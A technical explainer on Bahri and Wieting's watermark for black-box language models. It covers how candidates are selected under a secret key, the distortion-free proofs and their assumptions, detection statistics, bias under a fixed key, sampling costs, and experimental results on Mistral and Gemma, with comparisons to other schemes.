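# Bahri and Wieting's watermark for black-box language models

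## What the watermark is for and what access it needs

A text watermark for a language model is a statistical pattern in the model's output that readers cannot see but anyone with the secret key can test for. Most such schemes work only for the company that runs the model, because they change how the model's next word is picked. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Dara Bahri and John Wieting of Google DeepMind, 2024) describes a scheme that others can use too, because it only requires drawing text from the model. The user requests several continuations, scores each with a secret key, keeps one, and repeats until the text is complete.

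Detecting machine-written text by its style, without a watermark, works badly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Watermarking Text Generated by Black-Box Language Models* that OpenAI's own classifier caught only 26% of the machine-written texts in a set of hard English examples, and that such classifiers make more mistakes on text by non-native writers. Giboulot and Furon (2024) add in *WaterMax* that researchers know these tools' error rates only from testing them on particular datasets, and that the reported rates never fall below one in a thousand. A watermark's false-alarm rate can be calculated, provided the calculation's assumptions hold.

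### How a key hides in random choices

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the logits into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability is almost all on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but spread over many words after "For dinner we had".

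A watermark can be embedded in the random draw. A hash function, which scrambles any input into a number with no visible relation to it, is applied to a secret key and an n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens. The result is used to produce a pseudorandom number, say between 0 and 1. The same key and n-gram always give the same number, but nobody can predict it without the key. The generating software leans towards continuations with high numbers, and the text still reads normally. The key's holder can later recompute the numbers and find that their average is higher than expected by chance.

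In unmarked text the numbers average about 0.5. Over 100 different n-grams, that average typically varies by only about 0.03, and an average of 0.60 or higher would occur by chance roughly three times in 10,000. Anyone with the text and the key can run this test without access to the model.

### Who has which access

White-box access means access to the model's probabilities, or its logits, for the next token. An engineer who runs an open model on her own machine has it. Black-box access means the ability to sample text from the model without seeing those probabilities. A customer who sends prompts to a commercial API (an interface through which one program uses another company's model) has only black-box access. The best-known watermark, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, raises the logits of a secret subset of tokens at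 every step, which an API customer cannot do.

Companies that build on somebody else's model might want to add their own watermark. Yang and colleagues give healthcare and finance applications as examples. Suppose a firm sells a health-advice app that runs on a large provider's model, and a dubious leaflet begins to circulate under the firm's name. If the provider puts the same watermark in every customer's text, that mark can't show whether the firm's app wrote the leaflet, so the firm needs its own key. Bahri and Wieting designed their experiments partly with this case in mind, using unmarked texts from the same model as the marked ones rather than from human writers. If the firm's own clients resell its output, each of them can also add its own mark to the text under a separate key and test for it without knowing about the other marks.

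Providers of generative AI systems also have a legal reason to watermark, because Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires them to mark their output in a machine-readable way.

Bahri and Wieting say model providers withhold logits mainly for security. They cite 2024 work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who showed that an attacker can steal parts of a production model through an API that exposes logits. They also mention the engineering effort. In *PostMark*, Chang, Krishna and colleagues (2024) attribute the reluctance to fear of distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model to imitate an expensive one. *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (2023) cites only general commercial reasons. These are all researchers' explanations of what providers do, but they are broadly consistent.

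Bahri and Wieting's scheme works with black-box access, but the customer must be able to draw several different continuations of the same prompt, append the chosen one, and ask the model to carry on. An API that always returns the single most likely text won't work, because there would be nothing to choose between. It helps if the customer can cap the length of each continuation, or block, at some number of tokens k. Where the API offers no cap, Bahri and Wieting suggest working with whatever length comes back, but long blocks mean fewer choices per text and a weaker watermark. The customer pays for all m candidates for each block, although only one is kept.

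### Terms and measures

Entropy measures how uncertain the model's choice of next token is, here in units called nats. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 nats, and twenty give 3.0. If one token has 99% of the probability and another has the rest, the entropy is 0.06 nats, which leaves almost no variation for a watermark to use. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, Bahri and Wieting found that the average entropy of most responses was between 0.5 and 3 nats.

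Training a model to follow instructions tends to reduce the entropy available for watermarking. Chang and colleagues measured 3.5 to 3.6 bits of entropy per token (about 2.5 nats) for the base version of Llama-3-8B and 1.3 to 1.6 bits for the instruction-following version. Companies mostly build on instruction-following models.

A watermark is distortion-free if, averaged over the secret key, a single watermarked output has the same distribution as ordinary model output. Suppose the model would continue "She adopted a" with "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30%. One key may give "dog" the higher number at this spot, and another may give it to "cat". The scheme is distortion-free if "cat" still comes out 70% of the time across all the keys the firm might have picked. This definition applies to only one output at a time. It does not rule out repeated bias, and a firm that keeps one key for a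 year will tilt the same choices the same way each time.

The p-value of a text is the probability that an unmarked text would score at least as high. In the example with 100 n-grams, an average of 0.60 has a p-value of about 0.0003. This is not the probability that the text is unmarked, although Yang and colleagues describe it that way in one caption. If only one text in a million carries the mark, nearly all the texts with a p-value of 0.0003 will be unmarked.

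The false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked texts that the detector flags. A detector that flags every text with a p-value below 0.01 should have a false positive rate of 1%, so it would wrongly flag about 100 of 10,000 unwatermarked student essays. The true positive rate is the share of watermarked texts that the detector flags. If it flags 900 of 1,000 watermarked texts, that rate is 90%.

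Both rates depend on the threshold. To compare schemes without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the probability that a random watermarked text scores above a random unwatermarked one. An AUC of 90% means the watermarked text scores higher in nine out of ten such pairs, while 50% is no better than chance.

A detector can have a high AUC and still be weak in practice, because AUC includes performance at thresholds too lax for anyone to use. Bahri and Wieting therefore also report pAUC, which covers only false positive rates up to 1% and is rescaled so that chance is again 50%. With four candidates of fifty tokens each, their scheme reached an AUC of 82.9% on Mistral but a pAUC of only 53.5%. Assuming the standard rescaling, the detector catches about 7 or 8% of watermarked texts, averaged over false positive rates in that range.

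### Earlier black-box methods

Before Bahri and Wieting, Yang and colleagues watermarked text without logits by swapping words in a finished text. A hash of each word and the word before it assigns the word a 0 or a 1, and ordinary text contains about equal numbers of each. Their program goes through the text, finds replaceable words that carry a 0, uses BERT (an older language model that is good at filling gaps) to generate synonyms, and puts in one that carries a 1. The detector then checks whether there are too many 1s.

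In their own example, a paragraph about flocking animals, watermarking lowers the p-value from 0.96 to 0.00004, which is strong evidence of the mark. It also damages the text: the birds now "locate nutrition" instead of food, and flocking "is believe to have evolved". The method can use only words that have good synonyms, and running BERT over every text requires extra computation. Paraphrasing can also make the mark nearly undetectable. When Chang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase marked GPT-4 texts sentence by sentence, the true positive rate fell from 99.4% to 1.4%, at a false positive rate of 1%.

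PostMark, by Chang, Wieting and colleagues, holds up much better under the same attack, falling from 99.4% to 59.4%. It uses a secret table to choose a list of words based on the text's meaning, then has a second language model rewrite the text to include them. By default the list is 12% as long as the text. Since a paraphrase keeps most of the meaning, the detector can rebuild nearly the same list and count how many of those words or their close synonyms appear.

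The watermark changes the text. GPT-4's answers grew from 301 tokens to 507 on average, and some of the added material was invented. One passage about an air force commander gained a sentence praising his attention to detail, which the original had not mentioned. On a test that checks generated biographies against Wikipedia, the share of supported claims fell from 40.2% to 37.3%, though it fell about as far, to 37.8%, with Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme. Readers may not object to the changes. GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, rated the marked version at least as good in 64% of pairs, and two human annotators who knew that words had been inserted could hardly ever identify them. Still, a firm that has tested its model's medical answers would presumably prefer to send them out unchanged.

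Both methods need even less access than Bahri and Wieting's watermark does. They work on one finished text, including one that a human wrote, and do not have to sample from the model.

WaterMax is the method closest to Bahri and Wieting's. Eva Giboulot and Teddy Furon have the model generate several texts as usual, compute a p-value for each under the secret key, and output the text with the lowest p-value. This basic version takes far too much computation. To catch 96% of marked texts at a false positive rate of one in a million, Giboulot and Furon calculate that they would need more than 3 million drafts of 512 tokens each. If they instead split the text into nine chunks and choose among 15 drafts for each chunk, they reach the same detection rate with as much computation as generating 15 full texts. That calculation assumes that nobody has edited the text and that the drafts' scores are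 independent of one another. The second assumption fails when the model's output is so predictable that it repeatedly produces the same draft, which is why Bahri and Wieting object that WaterMax's theory leaves out entropy.

Their main objection, though, is that WaterMax is not distortion-free. Giboulot and Furon call it "almost distortion-free", and both descriptions are fair. If four one-word candidates are drawn from a model that gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 30%, both words appear among them about three-quarters of the time. If the higher score then wins no matter how often each word was drawn, each word is equally likely to win over random keys, and "cat" ends up with about 62% instead of 70%. With drafts of fifty-odd tokens, exact repeats are rare and this effect mostly vanishes, which is why "almost" is fair.

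WaterMax has a second source of distortion. To keep the drafts of a chunk from resembling each other, Giboulot and Furon choose the first few tokens by beam search, a deterministic search for likely openings, instead of sampling them normally from the model. Bahri and Wieting sample every candidate normally, and their rule favours candidates that came up more often, which brings "cat" back to 70%.

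### Publication history

Bahri, Wieting, Dana Alon and Donald Metzler released the preprint in October 2024. Bahri, Wieting and colleagues (2024) also presented the work as a poster that year at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The later version for a watermarking workshop at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, listed only Bahri and Wieting (2025) as authors. Bahri and Wieting (2026) published the final version in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in February 2026.

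Bahri and Wieting point to an overlap with SynthID-Text, a white-box scheme that other Google DeepMind researchers published at about the same time. SynthID-Text embeds a mark in the same way as the version of their scheme that nests several keys, when each block is a single token (k = 1) and there are two candidates per key. The overlap does not extend to longer blocks, which matter most to customers without access to logits, because at k = 1 they would have to query the API m times for every token of text.

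## Embedding the watermark without changing the model's distribution

Bahri and Wieting build a reply in rounds, one block at a time. In each round, the firm's software does the following:

1. It sends the model the prompt and the text chosen so far, m times over, and gets back m candidates of at most k tokens each.
2. It merges identical candidates and counts how often each one came up. Call this count c.
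3. It lists the n-grams in each distinct candidate and hashes each n-gram with the secret key. The result is a seed, an integer that sets the output of a pseudorandom number generator.
4. If the same seed turns up more than once among the candidates, it keeps one occurrence at random and deletes the rest.
5. It turns each remaining seed into a number between 0 and 1, adds up each candidate's numbers, and converts the sum into a score u.
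6. It appends the candidate with the largest u^(m/c) to the text, and starts again unless the reply is finished.

Bahri and Wieting use n-grams of four tokens in their experiments. The first n-grams of a block include tokens from earlier blocks but not from the prompt, because whoever tests the text later probably won't have the prompt. However, the Python code in their appendix includes prompt tokens in the first three n-grams of a reply, so the detector computes different numbers for them. This mismatch hardly matters in a reply of 250 tokens, but anyone who copies the code should fix it.

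Step 4 is there because two candidates that share an n-gram would also share its number, so their scores would be correlated. If a candidate has no seeds left after this step, the software gives it a random unused one.

Step 5 puts candidates with different numbers of n-grams on the same scale. A sum of 1.5 is high for two random numbers between 0 and 1 but average for three. The score u is the probability that another sum of the same number of random numbers would be lower, so a sum of 1.5 gives a u of 0.875 for a candidate with two n-grams and 0.5 for one with three. Over random seeds, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however long the candidate is.

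Suppose m = 4 and the model returns the blocks of text A, A, B and C, with scores of 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.3 for C. A appeared twice, so its exponent is 4/2 = 2, which gives 0.6² = 0.36. B and C appeared once each, so their exponent is 4, which gives 0.24 for B and 0.008 for C. The software keeps A because its result is the largest, although B has the higher score.

### Why the exponent works

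If the highest u won, as in the WaterMax example, A's repeat would have no effect and A would win only a third of the time. The exponent raises A's chance to exactly one half.

To see this, let A's score be x. A beats B if B's score to the fourth power is below x², or equivalently if B's score is below √x. B's score is uniform, so this has probability √x. The same is true for C, so A beats both with probability √x · √x = x, which averages to one half over x between 0 and 1. If B's score is x instead, B wins when A's score is below x² and C's is below x. This has probability x³, which averages to one quarter.

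In general, a candidate that came up c times wins with probability c/m. Bahri and Wieting prove this with the Gumbel-max trick, a standard way to draw from a list of probabilities by adding independent noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability and picking the largest result. If u is uniform, −log(−log u) has this distribution. Ranking candidates by u^(m/c) gives the same order as ranking them by −log(−log u) + log(c/m), so the software in effect draws from the probabilities c/m. Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026), in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, apply the same selection rule to image generators and prove the result by the kind of averaging used above.

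A block that appears c times among the m draws is chosen with probability c/m, just as if the software picked one of the draws at random. Such a pick has the same distribution as a single draw from the model. For example, a block that the model produces with probability 10% makes up 10% of the candidates on average, so it is chosen 10% of the time. The next round continues from the chosen text, as the model would, so the same argument applies to every block.

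Bahri and Wieting prove in Theorem 4.1 that, for any prompt and any finite text, the watermarking procedure outputs that text with the same probability as the model alone. The theorem holds for any choice of m, k and n, under two conditions. The pseudorandom numbers must come from a continuous distribution, which rules out ties and is easy to arrange. The seeds left after step 4 must also be independent of one another, given how often each candidate came up, which is not easy to ensure.

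### Aaronson's rule

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had earlier proposed a white-box rule that works one token at a time. It assigns each token in the vocabulary a pseudorandom number u that depends on the key and the preceding tokens, then picks the token with the largest u^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token.

Bahri and Wieting's rule approaches Aaronson's when k = 1 and m is large. If the software draws thousands of single tokens, the share c/m of draws that are "cat" is close to the model's probability p for "cat", so the exponent m/c is close to 1/p. Aaronson's rule requires access to p, which an API customer can only estimate by counting draws.

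Aaronson's rule is deterministic once the key is set, so a user who sends the same prompt twice gets the same reply twice. Bahri and Wieting's rule chooses among m randomly drawn candidates, so when m is small, the replies still vary. Bahri and Wieting therefore describe their rule at k = 1 as a stochastic version of Aaronson's.

### What happens under one fixed key

The calculations above average over random scores, but a firm that keeps one key also keeps one fixed set of scores.

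Suppose a model answers some prompt "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and a firm draws m = 2 candidates using a key that gives "yes" the higher score. A quarter of the time both candidates are "yes", and a quarter of the time both are "no", so the key makes no difference. In the remaining half there is one of each, and the firm returns "yes". Its customers therefore see "yes" three-quarters of the time. Under a key that scores "no" higher, they would see "no" three-quarters of the time, so the probability of "yes" is one half only when averaged over keys.

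More candidates make the tilt stronger. In a remark after their proof, Bahri and Wieting discuss the same two-answer case with a very large m. Both answers then come up about equally often, and the one with the higher score is nearly always chosen. Anyone who has seen the first output can therefore guess the second, although two outputs of the unmarked model would be independent. Bahri and Wieting explain that their proof treats the key as fixed and that treating it as random "changes the story".

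That is a slightly awkward way to set up the proof. Under a fixed key, the scores in the two-answer example are constants, so they aren't uniform or independent random draws. Yossef and colleagues' version is cleaner because it treats the key as random. Different n-grams then get independent numbers, provided the hash behaves like a random function.

No other selection rule would remove the bias under the firm's own key, because that bias is the only thing the detector can pick up. With a given key, the detector is a fixed test that either flags a text or passes it. If watermarking with that key left the model's distribution unchanged, marked and unmarked texts would be equally likely to be flagged, so the true positive rate would equal the false positive rate and the AUC would be 50%. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark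 Key Collisions*, prove a version of this for watermarks that adjust token probabilities, and Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*, state it for repeated queries with the same prompt.

*SimpleMark* (2026) gives an extreme example of how little an average over keys can guarantee. Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of 1,000 replies, and each key corresponds to one reply that the software always gives. Over random keys, all 1,000 replies are equally likely, so the scheme is distortion-free. But the output never varies under any one key, and the key's holder can recognise every marked reply while wrongly flagging only one unmarked reply in 1,000.

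How much this matters depends on how the firm uses the model. A customer who reads a single reply won't notice anything, but a firm that generates 10,000 product descriptions from nearly identical prompts may find the same phrases in far too many of them.

Wu, Chen and colleagues measured the effect for several white-box rules by generating 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts under a fixed key. On a summarisation task, the average perplexity per prompt differed by 0.30 between two runs of the unmarked model, and by 1.89 between the unmarked model and a rule equivalent to Aaronson's. The difference was only 0.38 for a rule that uses the key to exclude half of the probability and then samples normally from the rest. Leaving some real randomness in the choice evidently reduces the effect a lot. This is a reason to expect a milder effect from Bahri and Wieting's scheme with few candidates, although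 the experiment did not include it.

In image experiments that support the same conclusion, Yossef and colleagues generated 60 images for each of 60 prompts, with 8 to 32 candidates per image. The diversity of images for the same prompt fell by only 0.5% to 1.2%. Text could well lose more diversity, because an image generator can produce an enormous range of outputs, while with blocks of one token the candidates are repeatedly drawn from the same few words.

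A firm can also spread the bias over several keys. Bahri and Wieting suggest drawing at random from a set of keys, but the detector then has to try them all, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm. With twelve keys and a 1% false positive rate for each, Wu, Chen and colleagues' formula gives an overall rate of about 11%. The firm can restore the 1% rate with a stricter threshold, but the detector will then miss more marked texts. *CertMark* (2026), which presents a white-box scheme with the same single-output guarantee, proposes adding a fresh random value, called a nonce, to the hash for each generation.

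### Testing the independence assumption

Fixed numbers can also cause a problem within a single reply. If an n-gram scored in one round recurs in a later one, it has the same number, so the scores in the two rounds are no longer independent. Bahri and Wieting's algorithm removes duplicates only within a round, but some other n-gram watermarks avoid this problem by keeping a history of the n-grams used in each reply, as Wu, Chen and colleagues describe.

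Repetition is common in lists and boilerplate. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, report that hashing n-grams produced noticeable bias on prompts such as a request for a list of 20 movies. They therefore say that Aaronson's scheme is not distortion-free, while Bahri and Wieting say that it is. The disagreement is mostly about whether reusing n-grams is a flaw in the rule or a violation of its assumptions.

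Bahri and Wieting acknowledge that their independence assumption is reasonable in some cases and "blatantly violated" in others, for example when the n-grams within a candidate are strongly correlated. To test it, they watermarked Mistral's replies to 20 random prompts with m = 32, recorded the score u of every candidate in every round, and pooled the scores. If the seeds are independent, the pooled scores should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap, across all values, between the share of scores below a value and the share expected from an even spread.

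| Tokens per n-gram (n) | Tokens per block (k) | Scores pooled | Largest gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 38,605 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |
| 3 | 1 | 38,997 | 0.012 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 1 | 27,055 | 0.050 | 6 × 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| 1 | 1 | 21,185 | 0.092 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵⁶ |
| 4 | 10 | 15,655 | 0.010 | 0.067 |

With single-token blocks, the test rejects independence at every n, including the n = 4 that Bahri and Wieting use. At n = 4 the gap is small: the share of scores below any value is at most 1.2 percentage points from its expected value, and the p-value is tiny mainly because there are so many scores. At n = 1 the gap is 9.2 points, because each token always has the same number and common words like "the" bring that number into many rounds. Longer n-grams recur less often, but changing one word alters more of them, which makes the watermark easier to damage.

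The p-value of 0.067 in the last row does not reject independence at the usual 5% level, but the gap is nearly as large as with single-token blocks, and the test had less than half as many scores. The same gap among 38,605 scores would have given a p-value of about 0.0005. The test is also limited because scores can be spread evenly overall and still depend on one another. It supports the view that n = 4 keeps the problem small, at least on these 20 prompts, but does not show that the assumption holds.

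### Nesting several keys

The flat scheme described so far uses one key. The recursive scheme uses several watermarking layers, each with a different key. Each layer draws its candidates from the next layer in, and the innermost layer draws from the model. Every layer applies the selection rule described above.

In their experiments, Bahri and Wieting use two candidates per layer, so choosing among 32 blocks drawn from the model requires five keys. The selection works like a knockout tournament in which the innermost key determines the winners of 16 pairings, the next key determines the winners of eight, and one block is left after five rounds.

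Bahri and Wieting argue that since each layer's output has the same distribution as the model's, the layer above can use that layer in place of the model. Their proof also requires a layer's outputs to be independent, which their own remark on shared keys puts in doubt. The conclusion still holds if the keys are random and independent of each other. For any particular inner key, the inner layer is a slightly biased model. The outer layer preserves that biased distribution on average over its own key, and averaging over the inner keys then restores the model's original distribution.

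When a firm and its client each add a watermark this way, the required computation multiplies. If the firm draws 32 candidates for every block and the client draws two blocks from the firm, the model generates 64 blocks for each one the client uses.

### What the sampling costs

A 300-token reply with m = 32 and k = 50 takes six rounds, or 192 calls to the model. These calls generate about 9,600 tokens, 32 times as many as the reader sees. Shorter blocks give a stronger mark and don't change the number of generated tokens, but they require more calls (960 at k = 10 and 9,600 at k = 1).

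Each call also has to include the prompt and the reply so far. Over the whole reply, the model processes about 24,000 tokens of its own earlier text at k = 50 and more than 1.4 million at k = 1. An API that returns several continuations per request makes this much more manageable, because the reply then needs only six requests at k = 50. The software can draw the candidates within a round in parallel, but each round has to wait for the one before it.

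For firms that can't afford to draw many texts from an expensive model, Bahri and Wieting suggest drawing one and having a much cheaper model paraphrase it m times. Many of the paraphrases share n-grams, which weakens the watermark. The selection rule also then preserves the distribution of the paraphrases, so the firm gives up the guarantee about the original model's wording.

The scheme requires the model to continue a partial answer, which some chat interfaces can't do because they only accept new messages. A firm could paste the unfinished answer into a new message and ask the model to go on, but this changes the prompt, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the result has the same distribution as an uninterrupted reply. The firm could avoid this problem by drawing complete replies and choosing among them once, but each text would then have only one block, making the watermark much weaker.

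With white-box access, most of this extra computation is unnecessary at k = 1. The model computes its next-token probabilities once per token, as it would without the watermark, and the software can draw 1,024 candidates from them without calling the model again.

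## Detecting the watermark and how far to trust the result

The detector hashes each distinct n-gram in the text with the secret key, which gives the same numbers between 0 and 1 that the embedding software used. It adds up these T numbers and calculates how often chance alone would produce a sum at least that high. For unmarked text, the sum follows the Irwin–Hall distribution, which describes the sum of T independent random numbers between 0 and 1. This distribution has mean T/2 and standard deviation √(T/12), and it is close to a bell curve for all but the shortest texts.

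Suppose a leaflet has 100 distinct n-grams whose numbers sum to 58. By chance the sum would average 50, with a standard deviation of 2.89, so 58 is about 2.8 standard deviations above that average and the p-value is about 0.003. Bahri and Wieting use 1 − p as the detection score, which is 0.997 for this leaflet.

At the same average score, longer texts give much stronger evidence. An average of 0.58 has a p-value of about 0.08 over 25 n-grams and about 0.000006 over 250, because the total score's excess over chance grows in proportion to the number of n-grams, T, while its standard deviation grows only with √T. The p-value accounts for length, so a firm can use one threshold for texts of different lengths.

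### False alarms

Bahri and Wieting's Theorem 4.3 shows that a detector that flags every score above t has a false positive rate of exactly 1 − t, so a threshold of 0.99 gives a rate of 1%. The rate doesn't depend on m or k, which affect only marked text.

The theorem assumes that the distinct n-grams in the text are independent, but only their numbers need to be. This holds for any unmarked text if the key is random and the hash behaves like a random function. But if the detector counted a repeated n-gram twice, it would add the same number twice as if the repeat were new evidence. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) gives an extreme example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme, in which a 256-token text with a repetitive bullet list got a p-value of 10⁻²¹.

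Human writers repeat themselves too, so a detector that counts every repeat can flag too many human texts. In *ByteMark* (2026), which presents another watermark, such a detector flagged 5.1% of Chinese and 4.0% of German human texts at a threshold that should have flagged 2.28%. In *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025), Cai, Li and colleagues show mathematically that, in the cases where they can derive the best detector for Aaronson's rule, it discards repeats. Bahri and Wieting's scheme approaches that rule at k = 1 with many candidates.

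Discarding repeats within a text does not help with phrases that recur across texts. If a firm's key happens to give high numbers to common n-grams, many unmarked texts will score too high. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, warn that even a shift in the average from 0.5 to 0.505 can make the p-values of long documents unreliable. With Bahri and Wieting's numbers, that shift would raise a 1% false positive rate to about 2% for a text of 250 n-grams and to about 28% for one of 10,000.

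Fernandez and colleagues deal with this by trying 50 keys on 100 unmarked texts and keeping the key whose p-values are spread most evenly between 0 and 1. They then check the false positive rate on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. A firm using Bahri and Wieting's scheme could do the same on a smaller scale, with unmarked texts of the kind it expects to test. The AUC and pAUC figures below can't replace this check, because they depend only on the relative ranking of marked and unmarked texts.

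### What the theorems guarantee for marked text

For the flat scheme with one-token blocks, Bahri and Wieting prove in Theorem 4.2 that the AUC is at least

1 / (1 + 1/(3Tλ²α²)), where λ = (m/(m+1) − 1/2) / log m.

Here α is the average entropy of the m sampled tokens, in nats. If "cat" comes up three times out of four and "dog" once, that round has an entropy of 0.56. The maximum entropy is log m, which occurs when all m tokens are different.

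If α is at its maximum and the number of candidates m is very large, the bound is 1/(1 + 4/(3T)), where T is the number of n-grams, so the AUC is at least 97% with 50 n-grams. In real text, α is much lower. The maximum for 1,024 candidates is 6.9 nats, while Mistral's responses mostly average 0.5 to 3. With m = 1,024 and T = 100, the bound is 93% at 3 nats and 61% at 1 nat. At 0.5 nats it is 28%, which guarantees nothing because random guessing already gives an AUC of 50%.

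The bound is also loose. Suppose the model always chooses between two equally likely tokens (0.69 nats) and the firm draws 1,024 candidates. The chosen token's number then averages about 0.67, but the proof uses only 0.55 and assumes the largest variance that numbers between 0 and 1 can have. Over 100 n-grams, the true AUC would be above 99.99%, while the bound is 43%. At a fixed entropy of 1 nat, the bound falls from 88% to 61% as the number of candidates, m, rises from 16 to 1,024, although more candidates do not make real detection worse. The theorem shows that entropy and length matter, but the bound is too loose to predict a firm's detection rate.

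For longer blocks, Bahri and Wieting derive exact error rates in Theorem 4.4 by replacing the uniform numbers with negative numbers from a gamma distribution. They choose the distribution so that each candidate's total, ignoring the minus sign, is an exponential random variable with a mean of 1. The software keeps the candidate with the smallest of these totals, which averages 1/m when there are m candidates.

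With k = 50 and m = 64, a text of 100 n-grams has two blocks. The sum of their totals averages 2 in unmarked text and about 0.03 in marked text. If the detector flags texts with a sum below 0.149, it flags 99.9% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

This detector is a likelihood-ratio test. For each n-gram, it calculates how many times likelier the number is in marked text than in unmarked text, and it adds up the logarithms of these ratios. If the theorem's assumptions hold, no other test catches more marked texts at the same false positive rate. (The theorem's wording swaps the two hypotheses, assigning the unmarked distribution to watermarked text, but the proof has them the right way round.)

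The 99.9% is a best case because it depends on the strong assumptions that the candidates are all different and that no n-gram occurs twice among them. On real Mistral replies with k = 10 and m = 32, this test reached an AUC of only 82.1%, against 98.2% for the ordinary sum of uniform numbers.

### A ceiling on detection

Yossef and colleagues prove that if a watermark chooses one complete output from N independent samples, the detector's true positive rate can't exceed N times its false positive rate, for any choice of score. The detector can flag the chosen output only if it would flag at least one of the N samples. Each sample is ordinary model output, so the detector flags it with a probability equal to the false positive rate, and the probability that it flags at least one is at most N times as high.

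The same argument extends to a text built from B blocks. If the firm continued every candidate instead of only the winner, the m candidates from the first round would grow into m² texts after two rounds and m^B after B rounds. Each of these texts, taken alone, is an ordinary sample from the model, and the text the firm actually sends is one of them. The detector's true positive rate is therefore at most m^B times its false positive rate.

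This is why short blocks help so much. Suppose a firm draws 32 candidates per block for a 100-token reply and wants at most one false alarm in a million. If it chooses among complete replies, it can catch at most 0.003% of marked texts. With two blocks of 50 tokens the limit rises to 0.1%, and with four blocks of 25 it exceeds 100%, so it no longer restricts detection. The model generates 3,200 tokens in all three cases.

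A scheme can fall well short of its ceiling. In the gamma example above, at a false positive rate of one in 10,000, the ceiling is 41%, but the test would detect only 23% of marked texts even under ideal assumptions. The detection rate is even lower for predictable text, because many of the candidates are identical.

Testing several outputs together raises the limit on detection performance, just as adding blocks does. Yossef and colleagues watermarked images from OpenAI's image API by choosing among eight candidates for each. The AUC was 81.5% for single images and 97.8% for batches of five. A firm could likewise pool several short texts if it has good reason to think they come from the same source.

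### What the experiments found

For their main experiment, Bahri and Wieting used Mistral-7B-Instruct and 5,233 prompts from Dolly, a public set of instructions for tasks such as brainstorming, summarising and answering general questions. They kept each reply between 250 and 300 tokens, blocking the end-of-reply token until the model had written 250. They then converted the replies to plain text and back to tokens, as a real detector would have to, and cut them to seven lengths between 25 and 250 tokens. Unless stated otherwise, the AUCs below pool all seven lengths.

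The unmarked texts were Mistral's replies to the same prompts, generated by always taking the most likely token. Telling marked replies from these is harder than telling them from human text, because marked and unmarked replies share more n-grams. Using normally sampled replies instead barely changed the results.

With one-token blocks, the AUC rose from 90.2% with two candidates to 95.8% with four and 97.7% with 16, then stayed flat up to 1,024 candidates. The table shows AUC for three block lengths, with pAUC in brackets.

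| Candidates (m) | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.8% (82.9%) | 93.8% (72.7%) | 82.9% (53.5%) |
| 16 | 97.7% (89.7%) | 97.8% (87.0%) | 92.7% (66.7%) |
| 32 | 97.8% (90.2%) | 98.2% (89.0%) | 94.2% (71.6%) |

At m = 32, lengthening the blocks from one token to 50 lowers the AUC from 97.8% to 94.2%. The drop in pAUC is much more serious. Assuming the standard rescaling, the detector catches about 80% of marked texts with one-token blocks and about 43% with 50-token blocks, averaged over false positive rates up to 1%. Short texts probably account for part of the drop, since a text of 25 or 50 tokens contains at most one 50-token block.

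Bahri and Wieting conclude that longer blocks weaken detection, but their figures for k = 10 are more encouraging. With 16 or 32 candidates, ten-token blocks do about as well as one-token blocks. Ten-token blocks do better with Gemma-7B-Instruct, another small open model, tested on 4,885 questions from a forum for simple explanations. With 16 candidates, the AUC is 94.7% at k = 10 and 92.4% at k = 1. This is probably because Gemma's next token is often nearly certain, so one-token candidates are frequently all the same, while ten-token candidates usually differ somewhere. Using k = 10 also helps API customers because it needs only a tenth as many rounds.

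Gemma's text is also harder to mark in general. Its unmarked replies have a perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to the model) of 1.6, against 3.5 for Mistral's. With k = 1 and m = 1,024, the AUC is 93.2% for Gemma and 97.7% for Mistral. Detection also improved with the entropy of the replies within the Mistral experiment.

Entropy also varies with the prompt. In *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, Bahri and Wieting (2025) found that accuracy across several watermarks was about 10 percentage points lower for the 20% of prompts with the least entropy than for the 20% with the most.

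In that paper they also tried combining the watermark score with a classifier that recognises machine-written text by its style. On 100-token Gemma replies and human answers to the same prompts, their scheme classified 89.9% correctly with k = 1 and m = 1,024. The classifier, a fine-tuned version of the older language model RoBERTa, was correct on 85.2%, and the combination on 98.6%. But the classifier doesn't use the key, so it can't distinguish text from a firm's own app from other text by the same model. The firm also can't calculate the combined score's false positive rate in advance.

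### Which score to use

Fisher's method is an alternative to simply adding up the numbers. It turns each number R into a p-value, 1 − R, then adds up −2 log(1 − R) over all T n-grams and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom. Numbers close to 1 count for much more than they do in the plain sum. An n-gram in unmarked text adds 2 on average, but one with a number of 0.99 adds 9.2.

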